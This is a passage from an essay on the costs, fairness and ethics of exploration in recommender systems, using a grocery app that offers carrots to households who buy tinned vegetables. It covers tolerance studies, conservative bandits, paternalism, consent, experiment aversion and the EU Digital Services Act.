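The most obvious drawback of exploration is worse recommendations now. Regret measures this loss, which also appeared as lower accuracy when Chen, Wang and colleagues used entropy regularisation. Exploration also uses up attention, because people have to look at each unwanted suggestion before they can dismiss it. Trying an option takes money and time, and may end in a dinner that nobody eats. A bandit algorithm that counts only purchases as rewards does not measure the wasted attention or the uneaten dinner.

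A trial can also do harm by producing misleading evidence, so a badly run trial may be worse than none. For example, if free carrots rot in the fridge, the app may stop showing carrots. Knight describes a similar problem with music, where low engagement can mean that a song is bad or that the listener hasn't yet heard enough of its style. Platforms usually measure engagement over weeks or months, but tastes can take years to develop.

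### How much exploration people tolerate

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, asked over 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. People could save films to a shortlist, and a panel showed five more films based on what they had saved. For exploration, the researchers replaced anywhere from none to all five of these recommendations with random films. They used random films to find out how much harm exploration could do at worst.

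Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, the team's own summary, reports that including one or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. Including more than two significantly lowered all three ratings, and fairly abruptly. People also interacted much less with the panel, so heavy exploration annoyed them and collected less information per slot.

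One or two random films may have done some harm even though the study found no significant effect. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 100 people, and a comparison of two such groups would probably miss a difference smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. The study supports giving one or two slots in five on a screen to exploration, but because ignoring a film takes almost no effort, it provides little evidence about replacing two dinners in five.

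The way exploratory items are presented may reduce the downside of showing them. Recommenders usually mix these items into the list without marking them. In *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Kim, 2021), 94 online workers chose films using two interfaces. One interface mixed exploratory films into both of its lists, while the other put them in a separate, labelled list. With the labelled list, people gave significantly more feedback on exploratory films and rated the system higher for trust and satisfaction. But this design also kept the other list free of exploratory films, so the improvement may not be due to the label alone. A grocery app could do both by putting a shelf marked "new to you" below the household's usual products.

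### Whether more novelty eventually stops helping

Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, try to locate the point at which more exploration stops helping a particular person. They call a user saturated when slightly more exploration would bring no further benefit on average:

$$\frac{dB(x)}{dx} \le 0$$

Here $x$ is the amount of exploration, measured, for example, by how evenly the recommendations are spread across categories, and $B(x)$ is the average benefit to that user. The definition covers a plateau as well as a decline, so a saturated user isn't necessarily worse off.

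They used two public datasets. MovieLens-1M has about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, and the Last.fm data contain about 19 million interactions between 1,000 listeners and 17,632 items. Four standard recommenders produced lists based on the earlier part of each person's history. The researchers grouped the lists by how much exploration they contained and checked how often the lists in each group included the item the person chose next. On Last.fm, this hit rate fell steadily as exploration increased for one recommender, and rose and then levelled off for another. On MovieLens, the curves were mostly flatter. Users with short histories reached saturation earliest.

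These results give little evidence of what people will tolerate, because the users never saw the lists. A hit means only that the recommender predicted a choice the person made anyway. By this standard, recommending carrots to a household that couldn't buy them would always count as a failure, even if the household would have liked them. The amount of exploration also depended on the recommender's design and wasn't randomized, so the more varied lists may have been made for people whose choices were harder to predict.

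The result for short histories could be a statistical artefact. Ayiku and colleagues place a user's saturation point at the first level of exploration at which the average benefit does not rise. Suppose exploration makes no difference and every list has a 10% chance of a hit. A user with two lists at each level would appear saturated at the first comparison 84% of the time, mostly because both levels had no hits, compared with about 57% for a user with 50 lists at each level.

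*Exploration on Demand* (2025) reports a similar pattern using language models as judges. When the system knew only ten past interactions, the judges preferred ten-item lists without exploration 62.3% of the time. With 50 past interactions, they preferred the exploratory lists 60.8% of the time. The suggested explanation is that a system with little history can't choose good exploratory items. That would be a fault in the system, not a limit on the person's tolerance. The household has two years of orders, but they are all for tins, so the app also has little basis for choosing good exploratory items.

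By contrast, when Su and colleagues removed content from a short-video platform, the number of satisfied users fell roughly in proportion to the loss of discoverable videos, with no sign that the benefit of a larger selection had levelled off. But they varied the number of good videos available, whereas Schnabel and colleagues varied how much of the screen went to random films. People could benefit from an ever larger selection and still dislike a screen full of random suggestions. To find the limit for its own users, an operator would have to randomly vary the share of exploratory items and ask people what they thought.

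### Who pays and who benefits

The people who explore are often not the ones who benefit. On a restaurant review site, some diners try new places and rate them, and everyone else can avoid the bad ones. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, calculate how large the free riders' advantage can be. Even with the best algorithms, regret for someone who learns alone keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of choices made, while a free rider who watches a competent learner can keep regret below a fixed limit indefinitely. The free rider only needs to see which restaurants the learner visits, not the ratings.

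That result assumes everyone has the same tastes. If tastes differ, a free rider needs to know other people's tastes and their ratings, and must be similar enough to some combination of those people. A village household with no fridge may not resemble anyone who has already tried the carrots. It would then have to do its own exploring, while town households could learn from one another.

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, show that a majority can also affect what a minority has to explore. In their example, a navigation app routes 10,000 drivers over two bridges with unknown travel times. The 9,500 majority drivers can use only the top bridge. Of the 500 minority drivers, 475 can use only the bottom bridge and 25 can use either. With everyone's data, an algorithm such as UCB has the most data on the top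 bridge, so it tends to send the 25 over the bottom one. With only the minority's data, it would tend to send them over the top one.

The majority's presence hurts the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always do nearly as well as the better of the two arrangements. The example shows that such harm is possible, but not that it is large. They set the gap between the bridges at $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ drivers, or 0.01 here, so the total loss from sending all 25 the wrong way would be only 0.25.

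They also show that if people's circumstances vary enough, a greedy algorithm can learn almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority nearly disappears. This is unlikely to help constrained users, because a village where nobody has ever seen carrots in the app lacks that variation.

Minimising only total regret may make the division of the burden of exploration less fair. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek (2021) finds that policies with the lowest total regret put the burden on the most disadvantaged groups whenever they can. Baek proposes using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains from cooperating. Suppose one policy gains the town 10 and the villages 0, while another gains them 5 and 4. The products are 0 and 20, so the Nash solution picks the second policy, although its total is 9 instead of 10. Baek tests the approach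 on dosing of warfarin, a blood thinner, across races and age groups, and shows that fairness need not add much to total regret. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) goes further and minimises the regret of whichever group has the most.

Sparing a group from all exploration can be unfair too. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out that giving every patient the treatment that currently looks best may slow learning and leave some people without information they need. Villages left out of every trial may never find out whether they would like carrots.

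### Why a failed trial costs a poor household more

Suppose two households each waste a dollar on carrots. One spends $20 a week on food and the other $100. If welfare rises with the logarithm of spending, as economists often assume, the poorer household loses $\ln(20/19)$, or 0.051, and the richer one loses $\ln(100/99)$, or 0.010. The waste therefore harms the poorer household about five times as much. The real difference could be larger, because the richer household can order another dinner while the poorer one may have to go without.

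By the same reasoning, a trial that saves money does a poor household more good than a richer one. This is a reason to have someone else bear the risk, not to exclude poor households. A free bag covers the price of the carrots, but not the cooking fuel, the cook's time or the missing dinner. A voucher the household could spend on tins if the carrots failed would cover more of the loss.

### Keeping losses within a set limit

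Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. After every display, a conservative bandit's expected reward so far must be within a set fraction of what a safe default would have earned. Per display, this means

$$\frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_t}{t} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0.$$

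Here $t$ is the number of displays so far, $m_1$ to $m_t$ are the average rewards of the options shown, $\mu_0$ is the default's average reward, and $\alpha$ is the largest loss allowed, such as 0.1. The algorithm first picks the option that UCB would show. It then estimates the total reward using the lowest plausible value for each uncertain option. If the total would stay above the limit, the algorithm shows the option it picked. Otherwise it shows the default.

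In the grocery app, sweetcorn is the default and sells 30% of the time. A 10% limit on lost purchases requires an average of at least 0.27 purchases per display, so each display of sweetcorn adds 0.03 to a reserve. Carrots might never sell, so the cautious estimate for them starts at zero and each display uses up 0.27 of the reserve. Nine displays of sweetcorn offset one of carrots. If purchases raise the cautious estimate for carrots to 0.10, about six displays of sweetcorn are enough.

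The extra regret from this precaution is roughly proportional to $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, where $K$ is the number of alternatives to the default, so halving the permitted loss doubles the extra regret. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Because the limit applies to the running total, an app that counted the 200 earlier displays of sweetcorn would have a reserve of 6 and could show carrots 22 times in a row. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead requires every choice to meet the limit. This prevents such long runs, but the app could not show carrots until evidence from similar products suggested that they would sell at least 27% of the time.

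The operator should limit losses for each household separately. If village households make up 0.5% of customers, the app could show them only products they never buy, and its total sales would fall by about 0.5%. A company-wide limit of 10% would allow this.

### A worked stopping rule

Suppose the app could show carrots in place of sweetcorn twenty times, losing an average of 0.2 purchases each time, or 4 in total. The app estimates a 10% chance that carrots are better, in which case they would add 0.1 purchases to each later choice. Over 500 later choices, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.1 × 500 = 5 purchases, so the trial is worthwhile. Over 300 choices, the expected gain is only 3, so the app should not run the trial. The break-even point is 400 choices, or four years at 100 displays a year.

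Stopping early reduces the expected loss from the trial. If carrots are better, they sell 40% of the time, compared with sweetcorn's 30%. If they are worse, they must sell about 7% of the time for the average loss to be 0.2. The household would then ignore the first ten displays about half the time if carrots are worse, but only 0.6% of the time if they are better. If the app stops after ten displays without a purchase, the expected loss falls from 4 to about 2.9, and even the trial with 300 later choices roughly breaks even. Continuing after those ten displays would add about 2.3 to the expected loss, for an expected gain of less than 0.1.

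The main simplification is assuming that twenty displays settle the question. They nearly would if 40% and 7% were the only possible rates, but a real app must also allow for 25% or 30%. Even when the true rate is 40%, there is about a one-in-four chance that the household will buy carrots six times or fewer in twenty displays, which looks no better than sweetcorn. An app that dropped carrots in those cases would gain only 3.75 over 500 choices, less than the loss from the full trial. A lower threshold would keep more good options but also more bad ones. To distinguish 40% from 30% by the usual experimental standards, the app would need about 170 displays and would lose 34 at the same rate of loss.

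The calculation also assumes that the household notices the carrots and can afford them, that its tastes stay fixed, and that it keeps using the app. It treats a purchase in five years as equal to one today. It leaves out the attention the trial takes and the bad dinners that may result, which would make the trial less attractive.

If carrots are better, dropping them loses 50 purchases over 500 choices, more than twelve times the loss from the trial. The decision to stop should therefore be temporary. The app could try again when it has a smaller pack or a lower price, since the earlier refusals are weaker evidence about the new offer.

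### Giving more weight to the worst-off

Some people would value an improvement for the worst-off more than the same improvement for anyone else. Suppose each gain or loss for a village household counts double.

| Who sees the trial displays | Who uses the result | Cost and gain, equal weights | Run the trial? | Cost and gain, villages count double | Run the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village household | Same household, 500 choices | 4 and 5 | Yes | 8 and 10 | Yes |
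| Village household | Same household, 300 choices | 4 and 3 | No | 8 and 6 | No |
| Town household | Village household, 300 choices | 4 and 3 | No | 4 and 6 | Yes |
| Village household | Town household, 500 choices | 4 and 5 | Yes | 8 and 5 | No |

When the same household bears the losses and gets the gains, the extra weight doesn't change whether a trial is worthwhile, because it doubles both. The weight does matter when one group explores for another. A trial in town for the villages' benefit is worthwhile only if a village household's gains are weighted more than 4/3 times as heavily as a town household's. A trial in the villages for the town's benefit is no longer worthwhile if the villages' losses are weighted more than 5/4 times as heavily as the town's.

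If the village's gains counted double but its losses did not, the trial with 300 later choices would pass, with a gain of 6 against a loss of 4. That weighting would be hard to defend, since the same household bears the loss. The fairer way to make the trial pass is for the operator, who can better afford the cost, to pay the household for its trouble.

Testing in town works only if the results also apply to villages. Town households can show whether the new carrots are fresh and whether a recipe works, but not whether a village household without a fridge can finish the bag before it spoils.

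## Consent and paternalism

A company that pays a village household to take part in a trial has covered the household's losses, but it still has to justify trying to change what the household eats. A critic could say that someone at the company decided the household's preference for tins was deficient, chose the alternatives, and ran a trial that may have changed the household's tastes. If the household now likes carrots, its approval is partly a product of the trial, so the company can't simply cite that approval as proof that the trial was justified.

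### Which acts are paternalistic

On a definition associated with the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, paternalism is interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, to make them better off. Seana Shiffrin proposed a broader definition in 2000 that doesn't require interference. On her account, someone acts paternalistically if he substitutes his judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly hers to decide, because he thinks his is better.

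| What the app does | On Dworkin's definition | On Shiffrin's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Adds carrots to the catalogue | Not paternalistic, since the household can still buy everything it could before | Not paternalistic if the app wants to find out who would buy them |
| Puts carrots at the top of the screen | Not paternalistic if tins stay easy to find | Paternalistic if the reason is that the household is wrong to prefer tins |
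| Rewards people for buying carrots | Usually not paternalistic, since the household can decline | Paternalistic if the reward is a carrot voucher because the company thinks the household would waste cash |
| Stops selling tins | Paternalistic if the aim is to improve the household's diet | Paternalistic for the same reason |

Whether a company is being paternalistic depends largely on its motive. A company that drops tins because its supplier has closed isn't being paternalistic, and neither is one that promotes carrots because they earn more, though the second may be exploiting its customers. Exploration has a fairly good defence on Shiffrin's definition, because a company that is testing a guess doesn't claim to know better than the household. The defence is weaker if the company tests carrots rather than crisps because it thinks people ought to eat carrots. The defence fails if the company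 keeps pushing carrots after the household has cooked them, disliked them and said so.

Paternalistic acts can be justified, as many people think seat belt laws are. But a grocery company has a weaker claim to act this way than an elected government does, since its customers can't vote it out.

### Replies to the charge

Defenders of exploration often reply that every ranking favors some options. The app has to put something at the top of the screen, and a screen full of tins also influences what the household eats. This is a good answer to the claim that the existing screen is neutral. Companies have used the same argument to defend experiments on their users, including Facebook's study of how the emotional tone of its News Feed affected people. An essay quoted in the blog post *what we do* (2014) responds that the objection to such experiments is about power, deception and autonomy. Even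 if a company has to choose a ranking, it can avoid misleading people about how it chose and let them change the ranking.

A second reply is that the app can add options without removing any. This is true of the catalogue, but on the screen carrots can take the first position only if sweetcorn moves down. With the weights that Chaney and colleagues used to approximate real clicks, an item that moves from first to second place loses 43% of its weight. A household that knows it wants sweetcorn only has to scroll for a moment, but a small farm whose products drop off the first screen may lose most of its sales. The app can reduce the harm by keeping the household's usual products where they were and placing the new ones below.

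Defenders also say that the household can refuse, and that refusals give the app information. But a refusal may only mean that the household didn't notice the carrots or couldn't afford them. Respecting refusals can also conflict with the earlier advice to try again later with a smaller pack or a lower price. The company sees a second attempt as a fair test of a new offer, but a household that has already said no may feel pestered. If the household gives in on the twentieth attempt, it may like the carrots only because they were offered so often. The app could let people choose between "not at this price", "not now" and "don't show me this again", and treat the last as final unless they reverse it themselves.

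None of these replies addresses the operator's profit motive. If carrots have a higher margin than tins, the company has a reason to judge tins deficient, whatever the household would like. An outside reviewer could check for this by comparing margins on the products the app explores with margins on those it doesn't. If the app nearly always explores higher-margin products, helping constrained users is probably not its main purpose.

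### Who may call a preference adaptive

Charities and governments that work with very poor people have faced the same problem for longer. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that they should neither take every stated preference at face value nor override the ones that look harmful. She focuses on preferences that formed in bad conditions, are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, and would probably change if the person's conditions improved and she thought them over. In Khader's view, an outsider who suspects a preference is of this kind should deliberate with the person about what she wants and why, and involve her in designing any help.

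Deliberation can show that the suspicion was wrong. A household might explain that it has no fridge, that the cook works nights, or that it eats fresh vegetables from a neighbour's garden. In each case, buying tins is sensible, and a response other than persuasion would be more useful.

Rosa Terlazzo's *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016) addresses a liberal worry that telling someone her preferences are adaptive can imply she isn't competent to decide what is good for her. That is insulting even if the aim is to help. But abandoning the concept could leave some people with little because they have learned to want little.

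Elizabeth Barnes raises a different objection in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Many disabled people say that they are content to be disabled, and others dismiss this as adaptation. Barnes argues that the dismissal is circular, because this contentment looks like adaptation only to someone who already believes that being disabled is worse. Similarly, the household's liking for tinned vegetables looks adaptive only to someone who already thinks fresh ones are better. Tinned vegetables are cheap, keep for years and can be nutritious.

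Barnes's objection is strongest against using the label to discount what people say about lives they know well, and weaker against offering them an option they have never had. An app can stock carrots, or ask whether people would like to see more fresh food, without a theory of why they buy tinned food. This seems the best course for a preference learner, which has a purchase log but can't realistically hold Khader's kind of conversation with a million households.

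*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes a lab study of a recommender that starts a conversation with the user about content outside her filter bubble. The researchers put people who got this dialogue and people who had to start the chat themselves in separate groups, because they reasoned that someone who has had her filter bubble pointed out can't forget it, which would contaminate a later test. By the same reasoning, an app intervenes just by asking a household why it never buys fresh vegetables.

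### Diversity for other people's sake

Exposure is sometimes meant to do something other than benefit the person exposed. In *Exposure Diversity as a Design Principle for Recommender Systems* (2018), Natali Helberger, Kari Karppinen and Lucia D'Acunto ask how news recommenders could be designed to widen what people see, and draw on theories of democracy that recommend different designs. If diversity matters because it helps individuals pursue their own interests, the reader should have a large say in how much she gets. But there is a case for showing her views she would not have picked if diversity matters because citizens need to understand one another's arguments.

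The second case isn't paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because the aim is to improve public debate and not the reader's own welfare. It can be paternalistic on Shiffrin's, which doesn't require an aim to benefit the reader. If what to read is properly the reader's own decision, a designer who overrides her choice because he trusts his own judgement more is acting paternalistically, even if he does it for the public's sake. On either definition the design needs justification, since someone has to decide which opposing views deserve the space. The democratic argument doesn't apply to groceries, because democracy doesn't depend on what a household knows about vegetables, so a grocery app's design has to be justified by its benefit to the household.

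### Hidden, labelled and user-controlled exploration

Kim found that people interacted more with exploratory films when the films were shown in a separate list headed "Random movies" than when they were hidden among ordinary recommendations. People chose them, saved them or opened their plot summaries 1.71 times on average in the labelled version and 0.97 times in the hidden version. About 27% of people chose their final film from the exploratory ones in the labelled version, compared with 11% in the hidden version. Operators who hide exploration assume that people would avoid items they knew to be exploratory, leaving the system with less to learn from. These results are evidence against that assumption.

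The labelled version probably also showed more exploratory films, because they filled one whole list instead of 40% of two lists. If all the lists were the same length, it showed 25% more, which is not enough to explain 76% more interactions unless people also found the films easier to browse. Hiding the films also had a drawback, because some people noticed that the recommendations were poor and blamed the system, with one writing that the "algorithm seemed to be bad."

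Kim's comparison can't show whether labelling leads people to worse choices. People rated their final films almost equally in the two versions, but Kim had excluded anyone who rated a final choice two or lower out of four. Random films are also easy to label honestly, but a label such as "new to you" on a product the app chose for its profit margin would be true but misleading.

User control lets a person decide how much exploration she gets. *Exploration on Demand* describes a film recommender with a switch for exploration. When the switch is on, about two thirds of the list comes from groups of films she has seldom watched. But the evaluation used 300 simulated users, and none of them operated the switch, because a language model only compared finished lists on their behalf.

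Preference for exploration was highest, at 72.7%, for five-film lists for users with 50 past interactions. But the recommendations matched tastes poorly. Only 2% of the ten-film exploratory lists for these users included a film that the person had rated highly in data kept back for testing, compared with 80% for a standard method. With exploration off, the figure was 3%, so the problem was how the system picked films within each group. A person who tried such a switch might conclude that she dislikes exploring, when she actually disliked the films it selected.

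Dingjan (2020), in *Exploring Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested a slider that let people set how adventurous their album recommendations should be. The test took place at Muziekweb, a Dutch public music library that encourages its users to broaden their tastes. Eight people took part in a pilot and 35 in the main study. All of them went through an informed consent form, and a university ethics committee had approved the project. Participants answered questions about their tastes and curiosity, then used the slider.

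In each of three rounds, participants chose among three sets of albums: one that followed their survey answers, one that changed a preference inferred from those answers, and one that was random. They chose the set that followed their answers significantly more often. When they chose it, they marked an average of 1.2 of its albums as unfit for broadening their taste, compared with 3.5 when they chose the random set. This is reasonable evidence that asking people how they want to explore produces better suggestions.

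Dingjan's study is weak evidence about the slider, because every participant had one. The slider also let people move in only one direction per round. It started at the system's guess and moved only left, toward less adventure, in the first round, only right in the second, and in a randomly chosen direction in the third. Someone who wanted less adventure in the second round couldn't ask for it. Dingjan reports that people significantly preferred settings to the right of the centre, with an average of 55 out of 100. But the reported test statistic, 32.5, is about what one gets by comparing 55 with zero. Comparing it with the centre gives about 2.9, without accounting for each person having contributed three settings.

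The participants had also volunteered, without pay, to help a library broaden tastes, and they spent an average of 45 minutes doing so. Most users of a grocery app have no such purpose. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) reports a field experiment with an interface that let people steer what they explored. It concludes that no single level of diversity suits everyone, which supports letting people set their own.

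Letting users control exploration has a drawback for those whose options have been constrained. A household that has stopped wanting fresh vegetables has no reason to turn exploration on. In Beijing, only about half the students who were given a free tool for reaching blocked websites activated it without further encouragement. If exploration is off by default, the people with the narrowest records may be the least likely to turn it on. A small labelled shelf of exploratory suggestions that appears by default, with a button to enlarge it or remove it permanently, seems a fair compromise.

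### The ethics of experiments

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in A/B tests on social media, which compare two versions of something on randomly chosen users, do not consent and seldom know about the test. It describes the risk as usually minimal, since most tests compare messages or formats. For sensitive topics, or for methods that might deceive or manipulate people, it recommends informed consent, or an explanation afterwards if advance notice would spoil the experiment.

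Bandit algorithms make ethical review harder. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) argued in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that systems that experiment on people autonomously raise urgent ethical questions, because they affect infrastructure that large populations depend on, such as transport. According to a related Microsoft project page, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, there had been very little debate, even among scientists, about how these experiments are designed and whom they affect. A committee can read the written plan for an ordinary trial, but a Thompson sampler runs a new small experiment every time it fills a slot, so the committee would have to review the sampler's rule, including which products it may try, on whom and how often.

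People may object to experiments even when they accept everything being tested. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomised test to find out which was better, even when there was no reason to prefer A to B.

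Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that more people can object to an experiment than to either policy it tests, even if nobody dislikes experiments themselves. Suppose 10% of customers object to free carrots because they think the company is lecturing them, and a different 10% object to free tins. An experiment that gives out both is objectionable to 20%, although each policy alone bothers only 10%. The fair comparison is between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less.

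For seven of the nine original scenarios, Dietvorst and colleagues compared ratings of the experiment with ratings of the policy each person found less acceptable. The average was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less acceptable policies, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. But each original participant had rated only one policy, so the researchers had to pair answers from different people, using a correlation they estimated from 99 new participants. The original team disputes that its analysis needed correcting.

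Later replications did not settle whether people have a general aversion to experiments. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports the work of Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, who doubted that they do. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the same team's direct replication had reproduced the effect. The six studies that didn't clearly reproduce it had changed many features of the scenarios at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered.

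The practical advice for a grocery app is similar whichever side is right. The operator should check that each version would be acceptable if every household got it, because one objectionable version makes the whole experiment objectionable. The operator should also explain why it is randomising. Rethinking Clinical Trials, summarising a talk by Meyer, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking whether they would help to find out. If the operator ran the test in secret because people might object, they would have no chance to do so.

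In slides for a talk, Meyer (2019) argues that organisations with captive audiences, such as health systems and schools, often have an ethical obligation to learn what their policies do by experimenting. The argument has some force for the app, since sending carrots to every village without a test would also impose an untested policy. But a captive audience can't easily leave. If the app is the only shop that delivers to a village, a household there may agree to a trial because it fears losing its deliveries, and its consent is worth less than a town household's.

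### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Its Article 27 requires online platforms to have terms and conditions that explain, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, it must let people switch between them at any time, from the place where the ranked list appears. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. These platforms must also assess the systemic risks of their services and pay for independent audits.

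These rules give people information and a way to opt out of personalised ranking, but they don't require a platform to label exploratory items or to ask before it tests a new ranking. A feed without profiling doesn't necessarily widen anyone's options either. The village household's screen might still show mostly tins if items were ranked by popularity. The Act's duties on recommenders exempt most small companies and apply to services that publish other people's content or offers. They would cover a marketplace for many sellers, but probably not a grocery app that sells only its own stock.

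### A checklist before the first box goes out

The level of consent should depend on how demanding the trial is and how easily people can undo it. One labelled shelf on a screen may need only a notice and an off switch, but a trial that sends food, changes prices or tracks what people eat needs explicit agreement.

1. Consent: Has each household agreed to the trial, knowing that it may change what the household likes? Could it refuse without losing its deliveries or discounts? The app should ask first and randomise only among those who agree, so that the groups remain comparable, though the result may not hold for people who declined.
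2. Exit: Can people stop with one tap and get back their old screen and saved basket? Can they have the trial purchases removed from the data the recommender learns from? If the product is one that people may be unable to give up after trying it, such as a gambling game, an exit button is not enough and the trial should not go ahead.
3. Disclosure: Do exploratory items carry a label? Do people know the ordinary price, what the company earns from the products it is testing, and what it hopes to find out? If advance notice of some detail would spoil the test, participants should agree to that beforehand and get the explanation afterwards.
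4. Independent review: Has someone who doesn't profit from the result looked at each version separately, at who bears the failed trials, and at the rule for stopping? For a bandit algorithm, the reviewer also needs the list of products it may explore and the power to switch it off. At least one reviewer should come from the villages.
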